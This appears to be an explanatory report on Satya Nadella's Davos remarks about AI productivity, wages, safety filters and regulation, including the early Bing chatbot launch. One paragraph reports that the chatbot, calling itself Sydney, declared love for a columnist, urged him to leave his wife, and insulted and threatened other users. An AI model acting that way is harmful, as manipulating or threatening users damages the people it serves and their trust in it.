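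When Schwab asked about layoffs in the technology industry, Nadella said that demand was returning to normal and that the industry, too, would "have to do more with less" and show productivity gains from its own technology. In February he similarly told Fortt that Microsoft's costs had been too high once growth slowed, and added that some of its bets had failed.

Slow growth can't explain the larger cuts of 2025. Microsoft announced about 6,000 job losses in May and about 9,000 in July, while its sales and profits were rising strongly. In a memo that July, Nadella called layoffs amid good results "the enigma of success" and wrote that total headcount was relatively unchanged. Because Microsoft was also hiring, the 15,000 cuts don't measure how many jobs AI had replaced. But they show that a company can produce a large surplus and still lay people off, which counts against the idea that distributing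 that surplus can wait.

### What researchers have measured

The first results of the best-known experiment on AI and programmers contradicted what Nadella had promised about productivity. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

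Results from sixteen people working on code they already knew well are a poor guide to programmers in general. The gap between their beliefs and the measurements matters more here, because Karpathy's post and the Davos executives' enthusiasm were also self-reports.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, and the results it published in February 2026 suggested a speedup instead. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part, or had held back tasks, rather than work without AI. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the 2025 slowdown should no longer count as evidence against them.

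Faster work has not reliably meant better pay. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect, including accounting, teaching and software development. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average. The economists found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

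This study is the most direct test of Nadella's wage argument, and it shows little link between productivity and pay. But its data end in 2024, and Danish employers may adjust wages more slowly than American ones. Most of the occupations were office jobs, so the study provides little evidence about the front-line staff he had in mind.

In January 2026 Nadella returned to Davos and spoke with Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock. He still expected AI to "bend the productivity curve" and create a surplus in every region, if it spread quickly and people learned to use it. But he now also warned that AI companies would soon lose the "social permission" to use scarce energy unless the results improved health, education, public services and the competitiveness of large and small businesses.

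## How were risk and regulation raised?

Klaus Schwab asked Nadella one question about the dangers of AI, almost four minutes into their session. Schwab said there was "a certain fear" of the technology and asked how it could stay "society oriented and human centred". Nadella's answer fills four paragraphs of the World Economic Forum transcript, and he spent most of it on AI's benefits.

### The exchange with Schwab

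Nadella called this "a design consideration" and gave GitHub Copilot as his example. The programmer is the pilot and the software is the co-pilot, and he liked the name because it "helps put the pilot in charge".

Whatever the software is called, a person stays in charge only by reading what it produces and being able to spot a mistake. Karpathy could do that with code. The farmer in Nadella's next story had left the whole task to the bot, and might not have noticed if it had chosen the wrong programme. Nadella's second example therefore showed a person giving up the control that the first was supposed to illustrate.

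Nadella then said that AI safety should be "a core consideration" at design time, even with AI spreading so quickly. He said the APIs Microsoft had launched that week had safety built in, both for harmful content and for "the context in which they're used", but added that "a lot of work needs to go into it still".

That sentence about the APIs contained Nadella's only concrete safety measure for AI, and Tobin cut it from the edited version. The Forum's press release puts his line about including safety at the design stage in a passage on protecting critical infrastructure, but in the transcript he was talking about AI.

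Schwab didn't follow up. He next asked whether ChatGPT and similar technology would quickly enter people's lives, and then moved on to the metaverse. Neither man discusses AI law, testing by outsiders, misinformation, chatbots' errors or the possibility of losing control of AI anywhere in the transcript. Schwab had invited the audience to ask questions, but the transcript contains no audience questions.

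Schwab and Nadella discussed cyberattacks at length, but neither asked whether generative AI would help the attackers. Schwab said the problem got worse every year and undermined trust in digital systems. Nadella recommended "zero trust", which means designing systems as if attackers had already broken in. He said Microsoft had seen signals long before the attacks on Ukraine and had helped move the Ukrainian government into the cloud. When Schwab asked why most companies were still not secure enough, Nadella advised them to use the cloud, which Microsoft sells.

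When Schwab asked about sustainability, Nadella volunteered one drawback of AI, saying that AI supercomputers "consume a lot of energy". He said Microsoft was working on the design of its data centres, their cooling and the power drawn by their chips.

### What could the safeguards prevent?

The APIs belonged to the Azure OpenAI Service, and Microsoft described the safeguards in its announcement that week. Developers had to apply for access and state what they intended to build. Filters checked the text going into and coming out of the model. Microsoft said that if it confirmed a developer had broken its rules, it "may ask the developer to take immediate action" to prevent further abuse.

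| Safeguard | Harms it could reduce | Harms it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Application with a stated use | Products whose purpose is plainly harmful | False applications, and approved products that give wrong answers |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Abusive, hateful and offensive text | Polite falsehoods, well-written scams and biased decisions |
| Action after a confirmed violation | Repeated abuse by the same developer | Whatever happens before Microsoft confirms the violation |

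These were sensible precautions for a cloud company selling a new product. Requiring an application also let Microsoft reject a risky use before anyone built it, which a filter can't do. But Microsoft approved the applications, designed the filters and decided what counted as a violation, so customers had to trust its judgement. The safeguards also applied only to businesses that used the models through Azure, and not to the executives at Davos who were trying out ChatGPT on their laptops through OpenAI's own website.

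The filters' biggest gap was factual error. They screened for abusive, hateful or offensive text, so they would miss a chatbot telling a farmer the wrong deadline for a subsidy.

### What did he tell the Journal?

Coverage of the Journal interview adds little. Sudhaman opens by reporting that Nadella acknowledged "significant risks", but the only worries in the quotations that follow are about jobs and how hard it is for experts to adapt. Windows Central's *AI tools will be built into all Microsoft products* (2023) mentions scams and malware, then lists Microsoft's protections. That passage draws on the Azure announcement, not on Nadella's remarks on stage. It also presents filters for offensive content as a partial answer to scams, although effective scams usually contain nothing offensive.

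The coverage reports one remark by Nadella on regulation, about competition authorities and Microsoft's planned purchase of the video-game company Activision Blizzard. This is only weak evidence that he otherwise avoided the subject. The Wall Street Journal's podcast of the conversation runs for 17 minutes, but reporters quoted just a handful of sentences and were writing mostly for readers who wanted to know about Microsoft's products.

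### Who else raised the subject?

Others at Davos that week were more specific about what could go wrong. Brett Solomon, head of the digital-rights group Access Now, told Axios that he feared phishing, impersonation and falsehoods aimed at human rights activists and journalists. Tom Siebel, chief executive of the software company C3.ai, said the company had turned down a large contract to help the US Army decide on promotions. He expected a system trained on past decisions to recommend white male graduates of the Army's academy at West Point, a bias that filters for offensive language would also have missed.

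A photograph in Bryan's *ChatGPT Makes Waves At Davos* shows Siebel with other speakers at a discussion of AI investments, including Hanzade Dogan, Jim Breyer, Lauren Woodman of the nonprofit DataKind and Kay Firth-Butterfield, the Forum's head of AI. This was probably the World Economic Forum's *Investing in AI, with Care* (2023), a 45-minute session about how investors could press companies to limit the risks of AI. It took place on 18 January, the same day as the Schwab session. Dogan also warned that day that getting AI wrong "could be the dystopia of our world".

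Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister, planned to join a panel on generative AI with a Sony executive on 17 January, according to the Reuters report in the Deccan Herald. The panel was probably the World Economic Forum's *Generative AI* (2023), which the Forum described as a debate about whether the technology would assist workers or replace them, and what it would mean for industries. The Forum didn't mention regulation in its description, but Barrot could have raised it during the 47-minute session.

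The law did come up at an event that Axios (2023) held the same day. Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, described the European Union's AI Act, which was still being drafted. Lawmakers were trying to set limits on AI without holding back European industry. Demis Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim, who led the AI company DeepMind, argued for an ethical framework from the earliest stages of development, and contrasted this with Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things". DeepMind sponsored the event, and their segment of the programme was the company's own.

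Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also spoke at an Axios event. According to Axios' *The chatter around ChatGPT*, he said AI would be "extraordinarily important for international competitiveness and the national security of countries". Smith was describing the risk of falling behind, which is a reason to build AI faster. Alex Karp of Palantir had made much the same argument to Reuters.

### Where did AI rank among the world's risks?

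The World Economic Forum's risk survey suggests that few people thought AI was an urgent danger when Davos opened. Each January the Forum publishes a report in which experts rate how severe a list of risks will be over two years and over ten. *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) ranked "Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies" last of 32 risks over two years. This category covered the negative consequences, intended or not, of technological advances, including AI, brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geo-engineering, quantum computing and the metaverse.

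This risk ranked last partly because the experts answered in September and October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They rated it 35.9% more severe over ten years than over two, the largest increase of any risk on the list, according to Brink News' *Longer-Term Risks Dominated by Technological and Environmental Concerns*.

A year later AI had its own category. The World Economic Forum (2024) ranked "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 29th over two years and sixth over ten. Moving from 32nd to 29th is a small change, and the two categories don't cover the same things. Misinformation and disinformation, which ranked first over two years and fifth over ten according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute, is a better sign of how far opinion had shifted. The Forum said generative AI had magnified that danger, so some of the concern about AI was probably counted under misinformation.

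### The law was unfinished

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiations were still under way during Davos. The proposal set duties mainly according to what an AI system was for, with strict ones for uses such as hiring. That approach is difficult to apply to a large language model, which can be used for many purposes, from screening job applications to writing poems. Lawmakers disagreed about whether the strict duties should fall on the company that made such a general-purpose model or on the business that used it for hiring.

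Microsoft had a lot at stake in this dispute because it sold OpenAI's models to other businesses and built its own products on them. Rules that fell mostly on the final user would have left more of the work of complying to Microsoft's customers. Nadella could hardly have explained this to Schwab in a minute, but he could have said who he thought should be responsible when a customer's product caused harm.

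The Act came into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under it. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

### Bing was the first test

Microsoft showed the public its approach to safety on 7 February 2023, less than three weeks after the Schwab session, when it launched a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The company began with a limited preview and planned to reach millions of users within weeks. O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft CEO says it’s important for AI to have ‘human preferences’*, quotes Nadella as saying that AI had to follow human preferences and social norms, and that "you're not going to do that in a lab".

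At Davos he had stressed safety during design. The two positions are compatible if a company removes the dangers it can foresee and then learns about the rest from a small group of users. But they conflict if those early users find serious problems. Jason Wong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, warned at the launch that false answers could damage Microsoft's reputation. However, Bing's answers included links to sources, so users could check them.

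The failure that attracted the most attention was a two-hour conversation published by Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, told him that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Other users reported insults and threats. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited users to five turns per conversation and fifty a day. It began to relax the limits within days.

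Microsoft responded quickly, and the limit was a reasonable fix because the problem got worse as conversations got longer. But a company can test long conversations before releasing a chatbot, so this failure is better evidence of too little testing than of a problem that only the public could have found.

In the week of the launch, CBS asked Nadella about AI escaping human control. "Runaway A.I., if it happens, is a real problem," he replied, according to Bove (2023), in *Microsoft’s CEO says A.I. could help humanity create a ‘utopia’*. His solution was "to make sure it never runs away", which restates the goal without explaining how to reach it. He was more helpful on where to start, saying people should first use powerful models where humans "unambiguously, unquestionably, are in charge". He also told CBS that new technology could be perfected only "in the market with real human feedback".

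### A fuller answer in January 2024

Schwab and Nadella spoke again at Davos a year later, and this time Schwab asked repeatedly about governance. A Washington Post headline, *The Davos Elite Embraced AI in 2023. Now They Fear It* (2024), suggests that the mood had changed by then. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Nadella said that the technology industry had to consider unintended consequences together with benefits, "as opposed to waiting for the unintended consequences to show up". He thought the industry's "license to operate" depended on doing so.

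The principle was close to what he had told Schwab in 2023, but now he explained how to apply it. He said developers of large models should evaluate them rigorously before release and use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. He said OpenAI and Microsoft had invested substantially in safety work before releasing GPT-4. For applications, he wanted regulators to use the rules of each field, such as health-care rules for AI in health care. He also thought global standards were "very desirable", though he wasn't sure they required a new agency.

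When Schwab asked whether he favoured regulating the input side or the applications, Nadella replied, "I would do both ends of it." *Microsoft’s CEO on AI and limiting ‘unintended consequences’* (Letzing, 2024) summarises his position as internal scrutiny for models and regulation for applications, which is narrower than his answer. Nadella placed deepfakes and bioterrorism among the risks that were "here and now", and treated loss of control over a self-improving AI as a separate, existential risk. To prevent that, he wanted safety measures and regulation in place before anybody used large amounts of computing power to build such a system.

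### Were the 2023 answers good enough?

Nadella's defenders could point out that Schwab asked him one broad question about AI's dangers in a session that also covered quantum computing, energy, layoffs and remote work. Nadella named a real safeguard and admitted it was incomplete, which is more than many executives do in a general interview. His later answers suggest that he was willing to discuss loss of control and regulation when an interviewer asked.

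Both examples Nadella chose were success stories, but OpenAI had warned in its launch post that ChatGPT could give plausible but wrong answers. Axios reported that week that everyone agreed such systems were too often "confidently wrong". Microsoft was about to put such a system in a search engine, where people go for facts.

The silence about errors is therefore harder to excuse than the silence about the AI Act or runaway AI. It mattered most in the story about the farmer, who relied on a bot to deal with the government for him. Nadella could have added in one sentence that someone still had to check whether the bot was right.
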